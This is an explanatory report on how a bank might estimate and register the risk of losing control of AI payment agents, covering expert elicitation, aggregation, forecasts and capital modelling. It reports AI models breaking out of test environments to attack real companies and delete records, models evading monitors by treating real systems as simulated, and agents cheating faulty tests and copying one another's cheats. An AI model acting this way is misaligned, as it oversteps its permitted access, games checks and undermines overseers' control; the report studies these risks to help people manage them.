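In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone the answers and often the reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. A review of earlier research, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of independent estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured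 methods.

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, discusses Delphi's weaknesses. Estimates can converge without becoming more accurate, especially if experts see one another's numbers but not their reasons. Because the experts don't talk to each other directly, misunderstandings can also go uncorrected. One expert might count a two-hour fault at three banks as a common-model incident, while another has a three-week failure at forty banks in mind.

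The IDEA protocol adds a proper discussion but keeps the estimates private. At the invented bank it would work like this:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads the storyline, asks what its terms mean, and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate for the annual probability. Asking for the bounds first is meant to reduce anchoring.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the estimates and asks for the reasoning behind the highest and lowest. To bring out hidden facts, the facilitator also asks what each person knows that the others may not. The group doesn't have to agree.
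3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second estimate, privately and anonymously.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second estimates using a mathematical rule.

The measured gains from the IDEA protocol are modest. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 76 people, who answered 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Of the 44 who changed a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, without becoming wider. Two of the eight groups became slightly less accurate.

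Hanea and colleagues also found that estimates improved after discussion in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, but they had no control group that made two estimates without talking. A second private estimate is not always better than the first. In one experiment in *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, 76 participants improved on their first estimates after a group discussion and 71 did not.

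When people have a stake in the estimate, someone independent should challenge it. In the *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), four US banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS) told banks to have a robust challenge process and to document the reasoning behind their estimates. They also required the operational risk function to be independent of the managers who run the business. At the invented bank, a challenger could compare the private estimates with the final ones, ask why the researcher moved from 20 years to nearly 500, and check what each person stood to lose from a higher figure.

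A challenger can test the reasoning this way but has no record of past common-model incidents to test the number against. Some banks hope AI can help. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, an article sponsored by a third party, a JPMorganChase manager and the head of a modelling firm discuss using AI to challenge scenarios. For this scenario, the invented bank would need a different supplier's model, because a flaw in the shared model could also affect the challenge.

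### Combining the estimates

If the invented bank had collected private estimates, it would have had five: once in 20, 100, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 years. The group estimate would depend heavily on the rule used to combine them.

| Rule | Combined frequency | Expected annual cost per €1 billion of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the annual probabilities | 1 in 80 years | €12.5 million |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 457 years | €2.2 million |
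| Median | 1 in 500 years | €2 million |
| Arithmetic mean of the return periods | 1 in 2,524 years | €0.4 million |

The arithmetic mean of the five probabilities is (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.0005 + 0.0001)/5 = 0.0125. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.0022. Averaging the return periods gives most of the influence to whoever thinks the event is rarest. If the bank ignores anything rarer than once in 1,000 years, this method would exclude the scenario.

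If the bank thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, probability theory implies that it should assign the incident the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. But the researcher's estimate makes up 80% of the sum of the five estimates, so the mean depends heavily on one person.

The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by factors of ten, and it gives the same answer whether estimates are expressed as probabilities or return periods. Lorenz and colleagues found that the geometric mean was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in 77.1% of cases, compared with 21.3% for the arithmetic mean. Their students were estimating quantities such as numbers of crimes, where a few huge guesses inflated the arithmetic mean, so the result may not carry over to the probabilities of rare events. The geometric mean was also too low on all six of their questions, by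 12% to 55%.

The two rules also differ in how easily one person can manipulate them. If the head of procurement changed their answer from once in 10,000 years to once in a million, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 1 in 80, but the geometric mean would fall to 1 in 1,149, and an answer of "never" would reduce the geometric mean to zero. If the researcher said once in 2 years instead of once in 20, the arithmetic mean would rise to about 1 in 10, but the geometric mean only to 1 in 289.

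For this scenario, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is probably the better default. The bank has no track record that would justify giving one expert's frequency estimate more weight than another's, and its managers probably have more reasons to understate the risk than to exaggerate it. Whichever rule the bank uses, it should choose it before seeing the estimates and keep all five estimates with the result.

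### AI researchers and the supplier's staff

No averaging rule can combine knowledge that the experts haven't shared. The bank's managers know how payments work and who can stop them, AI researchers know how models fail, and few people know both. The researcher who estimated once in 20 years might have assumed that banks take days to cut off their agents, when the head of payments knows they could do it in an hour. The head of payments might have assumed that the supplier's tests would catch any serious flaw. Both should explain their assumptions before making a second estimate.

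Neither group should defer to the other on credentials alone. Hemming and colleagues found that years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and that peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. Outside researchers may have interests too, since their reputations or grants can depend on the risk being serious.

The supplier's staff are the hardest case. They know how their company tests updates, how many customers run the same version, and which faults it caught just before release. They also want the bank to keep buying agents, and may be unable to discuss confidential faults. Hanea and colleagues cautioned that their results might not hold in groups whose members seek status or guard information, and this caution applies when a supplier takes part in a customer's risk workshop.

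The bank could therefore use the supplier's staff as witnesses. They would answer written questions before the first private estimates, attend part of the discussion, and leave before the second. If they offered their own frequency estimate, the bank could record it separately. Including a sixth estimate of once in 100,000 years would lower the arithmetic mean only from 1 in 80 to 1 in 96, but it would lower the geometric mean from 1 in 457 to 1 in 1,122.

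The most useful questions are about facts that an auditor could check, such as how many faulty updates reached customers last year. If the supplier admits that some did, the bank has good reason to believe it, because the supplier could lose business by admitting it. If the supplier says there were none, the bank should ask to see the test records.

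## Estimating how often loss of control could happen

The five people in the invented bank's workshop gave estimates for a common-model incident that ranged from once in 20 years to once in 10,000 years. Combining those estimates, by any rule, cannot make up for a lack of evidence behind them. The bank could look for evidence in incidents at other firms, its own record of no incidents, a calculation that breaks the event into steps, and published forecasts.

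### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

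In all four cases, a testing partner had set up an exercise in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
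| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | 1 | It broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

In August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. A testing partner's error had given the model internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted this as the third such case in recent weeks. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

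These events arguably count as contained incidents. The models did things their developers didn't intend, and nobody noticed in time to stop them. Anthropic's runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the company didn't discover the earliest incident, from January, until August. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't detected anything.

The incidents show that the frequency isn't zero, but they are a weak basis for estimating it at a bank. The models were taking part in a hacking exercise without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models, whereas a bank wouldn't ask a payment agent to break into anything. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that its new monitors, which can block a model's actions as it works, catch the behaviour reliably.

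The number of opportunities for an incident is also unclear. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. If each of the invented bank's 2,000 agents did one comparable run a day, they would do 730,000 a year. The bank would then expect 31 incidents a year at the first rate, or one every 94 years at the second.

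Even the number of incidents is debatable. Four of the seven runs repeated the same exercise, and all seven involved the same testing partner and a configuration mistake, so a statistician could count seven events, four, or perhaps only one. Incidents can also happen without such a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions.

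Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. A bank that had classified the incidents as supplier error would have had to reconsider within six weeks.

The incidents are probably more useful to the invented bank as evidence about detection. In the Friday evening storyline, a customer phones after two and a half hours. The real incidents went unnoticed for much longer, and Anthropic's first search missed one of them. A bank that has never searched its agents' logs can't be confident it has had none.

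### What a record without incidents shows

Suppose the invented bank has searched its logs and found no loss of control in two years of running agents. If the chance of an incident is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

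The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Two years are too few for this approximation. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% a year, so the bank's clean record rules out almost nothing.

Pooling records across firms lowers the upper bound on frequency, but slowly. Forty banks with two clean years each would have 80 firm-years between them and an upper bound of about 1 in 27. To rule out a frequency of 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 comparable firm-years, which would take them 75 years to collect.

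An upper bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Eighty firm-years without an event are consistent with a frequency of 1 in 27, but also with 1 in a million. A bank that wants a single figure could use Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the start that every frequency is equally likely. After *n* firm-years without an event, the rule gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 82 here. A different starting assumption could give a very different figure from the same 80 firm-years.

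The bigger problem is that the years have to be comparable, but the models keep changing. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through the simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A record from one of these models would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how often loss of control could happen with another.

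The bank can't assume that each new model will be safer, either. In July Anthropic noted that only its most recent model had recognised that its target was real and stopped. When researchers later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original result may have been luck.

If the supplier replaces the model every four months and only experience with the current version counts, forty banks never have more than about 13 comparable firm-years, so their upper bound can't fall below about 20%. Counting experience with older versions would lower this bound, but it assumes that the changes between versions don't matter. The bank also changes what its agents do, for example by raising their payment limits.

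When forty banks use the same model, their records of incidents caused by that model aren't independent. If the model has no serious fault, all forty will avoid such incidents together, so two years of records from all of them (80 firm-years) may provide little more evidence than two years from one bank. A record without incidents is even weaker evidence about irrecoverable loss of control, because there is only one world to observe, and if the event had already happened, there might be no banks left to record it.

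### Breaking the event into steps

When engineers have no data on a whole accident, they often estimate the chance of each step that would lead to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on reactor accidents, in 1975. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published papers that adapt the approach to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps, which they developed mainly for cyberattacks:

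1. **Choose the scenarios.** Analysts list combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, then select a representative few. One set of lists gave 560 combinations.
2. **Build a model of each scenario.** The model contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Analysts use past attacks to estimate what these values would be if attackers had little or no help from AI.
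4. **Choose indicators.** These are measurements of what an AI model can do, mainly its scores on standard tests.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts say how each value would change if attackers had an AI model that could pass tests of a given difficulty. They use the IDEA protocol.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

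The invented bank could use a simpler version for its contained incident. Suppose the supplier sends 12 updates a year, and 1 in 100 contains a serious fault. The bank's tests miss half of those faults, half of the missed ones get past its payment alarms, and staff take more than two hours to stop the agents in 40% of the remaining cases. The frequency is then

12 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.012 a year, or about once in 83 years

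This is more useful than a bare estimate of "once in 80 years", because the head of payments can challenge the 40% and run a drill to check it. But errors in the four probabilities multiply. If all four should be twice as high, the incident happens about once in 5 years, and if they should be half as high, about once in 1,300 years.

The steps may not be independent either. If the bank's tests and alarms use the same AI model as its agents, a fault that gets past the tests could be more likely to get past the alarms. Similarly, Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

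Experts using the six-step method disagreed widely even about cyberattacks, for which past data exist. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join a Delphi study, and nine accepted. The nine assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The researchers asked each expert to estimate ten values at five levels of AI capability, a total of 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

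The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Experts who were far from the group's average didn't reliably give wider ranges. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it.

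Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts', but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The two sets of estimates could imply increases in total risk that differed by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advised against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

Loss of control is harder to estimate because it has no baseline without AI, as Murray and colleagues acknowledged. For ransomware, an analyst can start with the number of attacks before AI and estimate how much AI increases it. For loss of control over AI, the starting number is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the frequency from scratch.

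Murray and colleagues believe their method can still work for loss of control, because analysts can identify an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But the actor is the AI system, and nobody has past data on how often it would attempt those steps. The bank needs to know how often a model would take them, while test scores mainly measure whether it can. If a model hides its abilities during tests, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

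A workshop of 22 experts found no solution to these problems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that loss of control lacks historical analogues, which makes it even harder to know whether a set of scenarios is complete. Because any set leaves some scenarios out, many current models may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Loss of control also has no shared catalogue of the steps involved, like the one for cyberattacks. Analysts also can't check their models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they model haven't happened and the models are meant to help prevent them.

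Participants still thought that imperfect models could be useful. Two models might disagree about the expected damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. The invented bank could use its calculation to compare safeguards, since halving the share of faults that get past its alarms would halve the frequency, whether that was once in 5 years or once in 1,300 years. The bank would find it much harder to justify using the same calculation to show that the risk is below an acceptable limit, because the calculation gives only a lower bound.

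### Turning forecasts into yearly frequencies

Forecasts are the only one of the four sources that gives a number for anything close to irrecoverable loss of control. They usually cover decades, while a risk register needs a chance per year. If *P* is the chance over *T* years and the yearly chance *p* never changes, then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

A 5% chance over 75 years is about 1 in 1,460 a year, and a 0.5% chance over the same period is about 1 in 15,000. A 10% chance over 10 years is about 1 in 95.

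A forecast without a deadline can't be converted into an annual probability. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, without giving a date. A 25% chance is 1 in 35 a year if he means the next ten years, and 1 in 261 a year if he means the next 75.

More systematic forecasts do have deadlines but are older. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which it asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That same year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

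| Forecasters | Median forecast | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 1 in 1,950 |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 |

The highest yearly chance is about 185 times the lowest, and discussion did little to narrow the gap. The concerned and sceptical groups looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap on average.

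Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The professional forecasters who were asked about Poland in 1983 made the same kind of mistake.

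Forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, and the superforecasters did so by more.

That is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction less weight, but it doesn't show that the high estimates are right. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it. Jackson and colleagues left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate such technical risks.

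None of these forecasts quite matches loss of control. Extinction could result from people misusing AI, which isn't loss of control, and people could permanently lose control of AI without going extinct. The forecasts also give no frequency for a common-model incident, which matters more to the invented bank because the bank can prepare for it.

### Whether the yearly risk is constant

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, but few forecasters would say that losing control of AI is as likely in 2027 as in 2090. With a 5% risk over 75 years, the risk for the coming year could therefore be much higher or lower than the conversion suggests.

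| When the risk arises | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| All in the first 10 years, spread evenly | 1 in 195 |
| Half in the first 10 years, spread evenly | 1 in 395 |
| Spread evenly over 75 years | 1 in 1,460 |
| Doubling every 10 years | 1 in 49,000 |

The first figure is about 250 times the last, a wider gap than the one between the concerned and sceptical groups. A bank setting controls for the next year or two therefore needs to know both when forecasters expect the danger and how large they think it is.

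The bank can check whether each forecaster thinks the yearly risk is constant by asking for the probability of loss of control over two periods. Suppose one says 2% over the next 10 years and 5% over the next 75. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 5% over 75 years would give only 0.7% over the first 10, so this forecaster thinks the risk is higher in the first decade than later. The bank should use about 1 in 495 a year for the first decade, and ask again when the supplier releases a very different model.

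### Whether to use these numbers at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters could justify such a probability with the record of similar events, but none are similar enough. They could also justify it with a well-tested theory, as physicists do for the chance of an asteroid impact, but no such theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no good way to check whether anyone's judgement about such rare events is accurate.

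By the 3/*n* rule, someone would need about 300 comparable forecasts, none of which came true, to show that a forecaster who keeps saying 1% is too pessimistic, and nobody has that many forecasts about the end of human control over AI.

They are largely right about irrecoverable loss of control. The forecasts differ by a factor of 185, their timing adds another factor of 250, and the bank has no good reason to prefer one over another. Entering "1 in 1,460" in the register would wrongly imply that someone knows the figure.

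But leaving the likelihood blank also has consequences. A register that ranks risks by likelihood and impact will put a risk with no likelihood estimate at the bottom, or leave it out of the ranking, and then nobody gives it a budget or asks about it at the next review. The organisation is in effect treating the likelihood as zero, which is lower than even the sceptical group's estimate of 1 in 64,000, and nobody has had to defend that figure.

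That is a good reason to record something, but a very low estimate can have the same effect as a zero. If the bank enters 1 in 64,000, the event falls far below the 99.9% standard, and managers can cite a published forecast to dismiss it. The bank would do better to record the full range, the source of each figure, and the words "no reliable estimate". It can be more precise about a contained incident, because drills and logs provide evidence on several of the steps.

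An unreliable frequency estimate can still support a decision if the bank first works out how frequent an incident would have to be to justify acting. Suppose a common-model incident would cost the bank €600 million, and a safeguard costing €1 million a year would prevent that loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the incident happens more often than once in 600 years. Three of the four ways of combining the workshop's estimates gave a higher frequency than that (1 in 80, 1 in 457 and 1 in 500), while averaging the return periods gave a lower one. The bank can therefore justify the safeguard without deciding which of the three is most accurate.

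Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommended that governments choose policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. Some safeguards don't need a frequency estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. The invented bank could require that no agent be able to edit the code that enforces its own spending limit, whether the workshop's estimate is once in 20 years or once in 10,000.

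## Estimating the loss and entering it in the risk register

The register needs a cost as well as a frequency. As with the frequency, a reviewer can challenge the cost more easily if the invented bank builds it up from separate estimates.

### Exposure, occurrence and impact

*Structured Scenarios* (Yao, Condamin and Naim, 2018) divides a scenario into three parts. Exposure is the number of things an event could hit, such as employees, buildings or computer systems. Occurrence is the chance that the event hits any one of them in a year. Impact is the cost of each hit, which a bank calculates from factors such as the time it needs to recover.

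The worked example is a cyberattack on a bank with five critical applications, each with a 5% to 20% chance of an attack in a year. Four in five attacks last 2 to 12 days and stop 20% of the application's revenue. The rest last up to two days and stop all of it. A computer then simulates the coming year a million times, much as in the older capital models, except that it simulates attacks on each application separately. To test a safeguard, the analyst changes one driver, for example by halving the recovery time, and runs the simulation again.

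The invented bank could describe its contained incident like this:

| Part | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The bank updates its 2,000 agents in batches of 50 | 40 batches |
| Occurrence | Each batch has a 1-in-400 chance of getting out of control in a year | One event in 10 years |
| Impact | A batch loses €1 million a minute. Half of incidents last more than 50 minutes, and 5% last more than 500 | Median loss of €50 million, 95th percentile of €500 million |

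If the durations follow a lognormal curve, about 22% of incidents last at least two and a half hours, as the Friday evening event did. Incidents that long would then occur about once every 46 years, close to the bank's original register entry of once in 50 years.

The hardest choice is what to count as one unit of exposure. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, Patrick Naim, one of the method's designers, explains that units must be independent and that finding the right size can be difficult. The 40 batches are independent only if a fault in one doesn't change the probability of a fault in the others. If all 40 run the same faulty version of the model, the bank has only one unit of exposure, and the event is no longer small.

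Condamin reports in *A pilot project for peer benchmarking of operational risk scenarios* that eight US banks tried the method on six scenarios. Yao and colleagues found that precise definitions made it easier to collect experts' opinions, but the banks' results still varied widely. For some scenarios, the 1-in-1,000 loss ranged from one to ten days of revenue. Part of the variation came from differences between the banks' businesses, and most of the rest came from how well the experts thought their controls worked. For the invented bank, the equivalent judgement would be how many minutes pass before somebody stops the agents, which a drill can at least partly measure.

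### From two percentiles to a capital figure

The bank can now estimate the loss at the 99.9% standard. It first fits a lognormal curve to the median and the 95th percentile. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the spread parameter is

σ = ln(500/50)/1.645 = 1.40

Next the bank adds the frequency. It could simulate many years, but there is a shortcut called the single-loss approximation, which assumes that a disastrous year contains one disastrous loss and not several moderate ones. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* gives it as

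*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)/E[*N*]

where *q* is the standard for the whole year, E[*N*] is the expected number of events a year, and *p* is the percentile to read off the curve for a single loss. With one event in 10 years, *p* = 1 − 0.001/0.1 = 0.99. In other words, the once-in-1,000-years loss is the worst of 100 incidents. The 99th percentile lies 2.326 standard deviations above the middle, so the loss is

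€50 million × e^(1.40 × 2.326) ≈ €1.3 billion

The approximation works well here because the chance of two or more incidents in the same year is only about 1 in 200.

Suppose last year's €12 million loss anchored the experts, so that they halved their 95th percentile to €250 million. Then σ falls to 0.98 and the 99.9% loss falls to about €490 million, which reduces the capital figure by more than 60%.

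Other choices matter as much. *Validating Operational Risk Models* (Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024), a guide by a working party of British actuaries, warns that results can be very sensitive to which percentile an expert's "severe" loss is supposed to represent. It also recommends trying different curves.

| Change to the contained incident | Loss at the 99.9% standard |
|---|---|
| None | €1.3 billion |
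| Anchored 95th percentile of €250 million | €490 million |
| €500 million is the 90th percentile | €3.3 billion |
| €500 million is the 99th percentile | €500 million |
| Weibull curve instead of lognormal | €980 million |
| One event in 20 years instead of 10 | €890 million |

Halving the frequency reduces the figure by about a third, much less than halving the 95th percentile does. So a bank with limited time to challenge the estimates should probably spend most of it on how bad an incident could get.

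The bank also has to check that experts are giving percentiles per incident and not per year. Kelliher and colleagues say experts often confuse the two. An expert asked for the loss that 1 incident in 20 exceeds might instead give the loss the bank would suffer once in 20 years. On these figures, that loss is €50 million, the same as the median, so the fitted curve would have no spread.

The bank can't settle these questions with data. The formula in *Loss Distribution Approach* implies that measuring this loss to within 10% would require about 11,000 incidents, which would take 110,000 years at a rate of one every 10 years. But the bank can check whether the answer is physically plausible. Fifty agents would need almost 22 hours to lose €1.3 billion, so an incident that began at 6 p.m. on Friday would still be running on Saturday afternoon. The head of payments can say whether anyone would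 be in the office by then.

That check might tempt the bank to cap its loss estimate. Kelliher and colleagues accept caps that reflect a real boundary, such as the total size of a portfolio. A spending limit is a real boundary only if the agents can't change it.

### A loss too rare for the 99.9% standard

A common-model incident could be far worse. The workshop's average frequency was once in 80 years. Suppose that 1 such incident in 25 costs the bank its entire equity of €20 billion. Such a loss then has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year.

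Considered alone, this event adds nothing to the capital figure at the 99.9% standard. The bank avoids it in 99.95% of years, so the 99.9th percentile of its annual loss from the event is zero. The single-loss approximation fails here because it gives *p* = 1 − 0.001/0.0005 = −1, which isn't a percentile. If the experts changed their estimate from once in 1,001 years to once in 999, the capital figure would jump from zero to €20 billion.

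Expected shortfall avoids this cliff by averaging the losses in the worst cases beyond a chosen probability level. In the worst 0.1% of years, the bank loses €20 billion half the time and nothing the other half, so its expected shortfall is €10 billion.

| Measure | Contained incident | Common-model incident that ruins the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | €13 million | €10 million |
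| Loss at the 99.9% standard | €1.3 billion | €0 |
| Expected shortfall at the 99.9% level | €2.4 billion | €10 billion |

The two events look about equally serious when measured by expected loss. The 99.9% standard counts only the first, while expected shortfall rates the second as four times as bad. None of these measures is wrong, but if a bank reports only one, its choice of measure affects which event its managers will notice.

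Adding separate figures for each risk makes matters worse, although many people regard it as the cautious option. Basel II required banks to do this when they couldn't justify their assumptions about how losses were related. Here the sum is €1.3 billion plus zero, but simulating both events together raises the combined figure to about €1.8 billion, because the common-model incident accounts for half of the worst 0.1% of years. *Loss Distribution Approach* warns that the sum isn't always the most conservative figure, and rare, enormous losses are the typical exception.

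Expected shortfall has its own weakness, since it depends directly on a frequency that nobody can verify. If the frequency were once in 20,000 years, expected shortfall would be €1 billion instead of €10 billion. Records from other banks are little help, because loss databases typically leave out companies that collapsed, as Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006) point out in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*.

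### Why irrecoverable loss of control has no euro figure

The €20 billion is the most the shareholders can lose, because limited liability means that nobody can ask them for more once the bank's equity is gone. Depositors, customers, other banks and taxpayers bear any further losses, and a register that measures only the bank's loss omits them.

This already distorts decisions about the common-model incident. Suppose the version that ruins the bank also costs everyone else €180 billion. The expected cost is then €10 million a year to the bank and €100 million a year in total. A safeguard that prevents the event for €30 million a year would be worth its price to society but not to the shareholders. This is one of the usual reasons for regulating banks and is not specific to AI.

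With irrecoverable loss of control, almost all the harm falls outside the bank. The bank's own loss is €20 billion whether the event ruins one country or ends human control over AI everywhere. At the sceptical forecasters' rate of 1 in 64,000 a year, the expected loss is about €310,000 a year. Fifty agents lose that much in under 20 seconds on the Friday evening. A manager who correctly ranked the two events by expected loss to the bank would therefore give the end of human control a very low priority.

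The bank could try to put a money value on the harm to others, as governments do for lives when they assess road safety or pollution. But governments use these values for small changes in risk to some people in a society that carries on. It is hard to extend them to an event after which there might be no working economy, no courts and nobody to compensate. Entering the loss as "infinite" doesn't work either, because at any probability above zero it would outweigh every other entry, and the bank could no longer use the register to rank risks. The bank should instead write in the impact field that it would fail and that most of the harm would fall on others.

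### Agents and firms that fail together

All these calculations depend on which failures are independent, and agents that share a model can fail together. Banks often represent such links with correlations, but Kelliher and colleagues note that data may systematically understate correlations for rare events. They recommend looking for shared causes, including systems that the whole group uses. For the invented bank, the obvious shared cause is the supplier's model, so it would do better to simulate a failure of that model directly than to refine its estimate of the correlation.

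Agents can fail together by copying one another as well as by sharing a flaw. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and only code that the instructions forbade could pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

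In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw a cheat that had passed the tests, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% at the end when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

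If a harmful shortcut spread to 30% of the invented bank's agents, 600 of them would be making wrong payments. The bank would lose €12 million a minute and pass the median loss for a contained incident in just over four minutes. The batches of 50 would not be independent, even if each ran a different version of the model.

These experiments don't show that this would happen at a bank. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the network agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Results also varied greatly by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The invented bank therefore can't use the 30% figure, but it can run a similar test on its own agents. It should test them in teams, since a model that passes alone could still fail when working with other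 agents. It could also keep rejected work out of the records that agents read.

Agents at different banks are less likely to read one another's work, so the shared model is probably the main link between firms. Insurers have been worrying about this link too.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times. An insurer with 1,000 clients can pay for a fire at one of them from the premiums of the other 999, but it can't pay if all 1,000 have fires on the same night. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a failure at a supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. The insurer Chubb agreed to cover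 some AI incidents but excluded events that could affect many clients at the same time.

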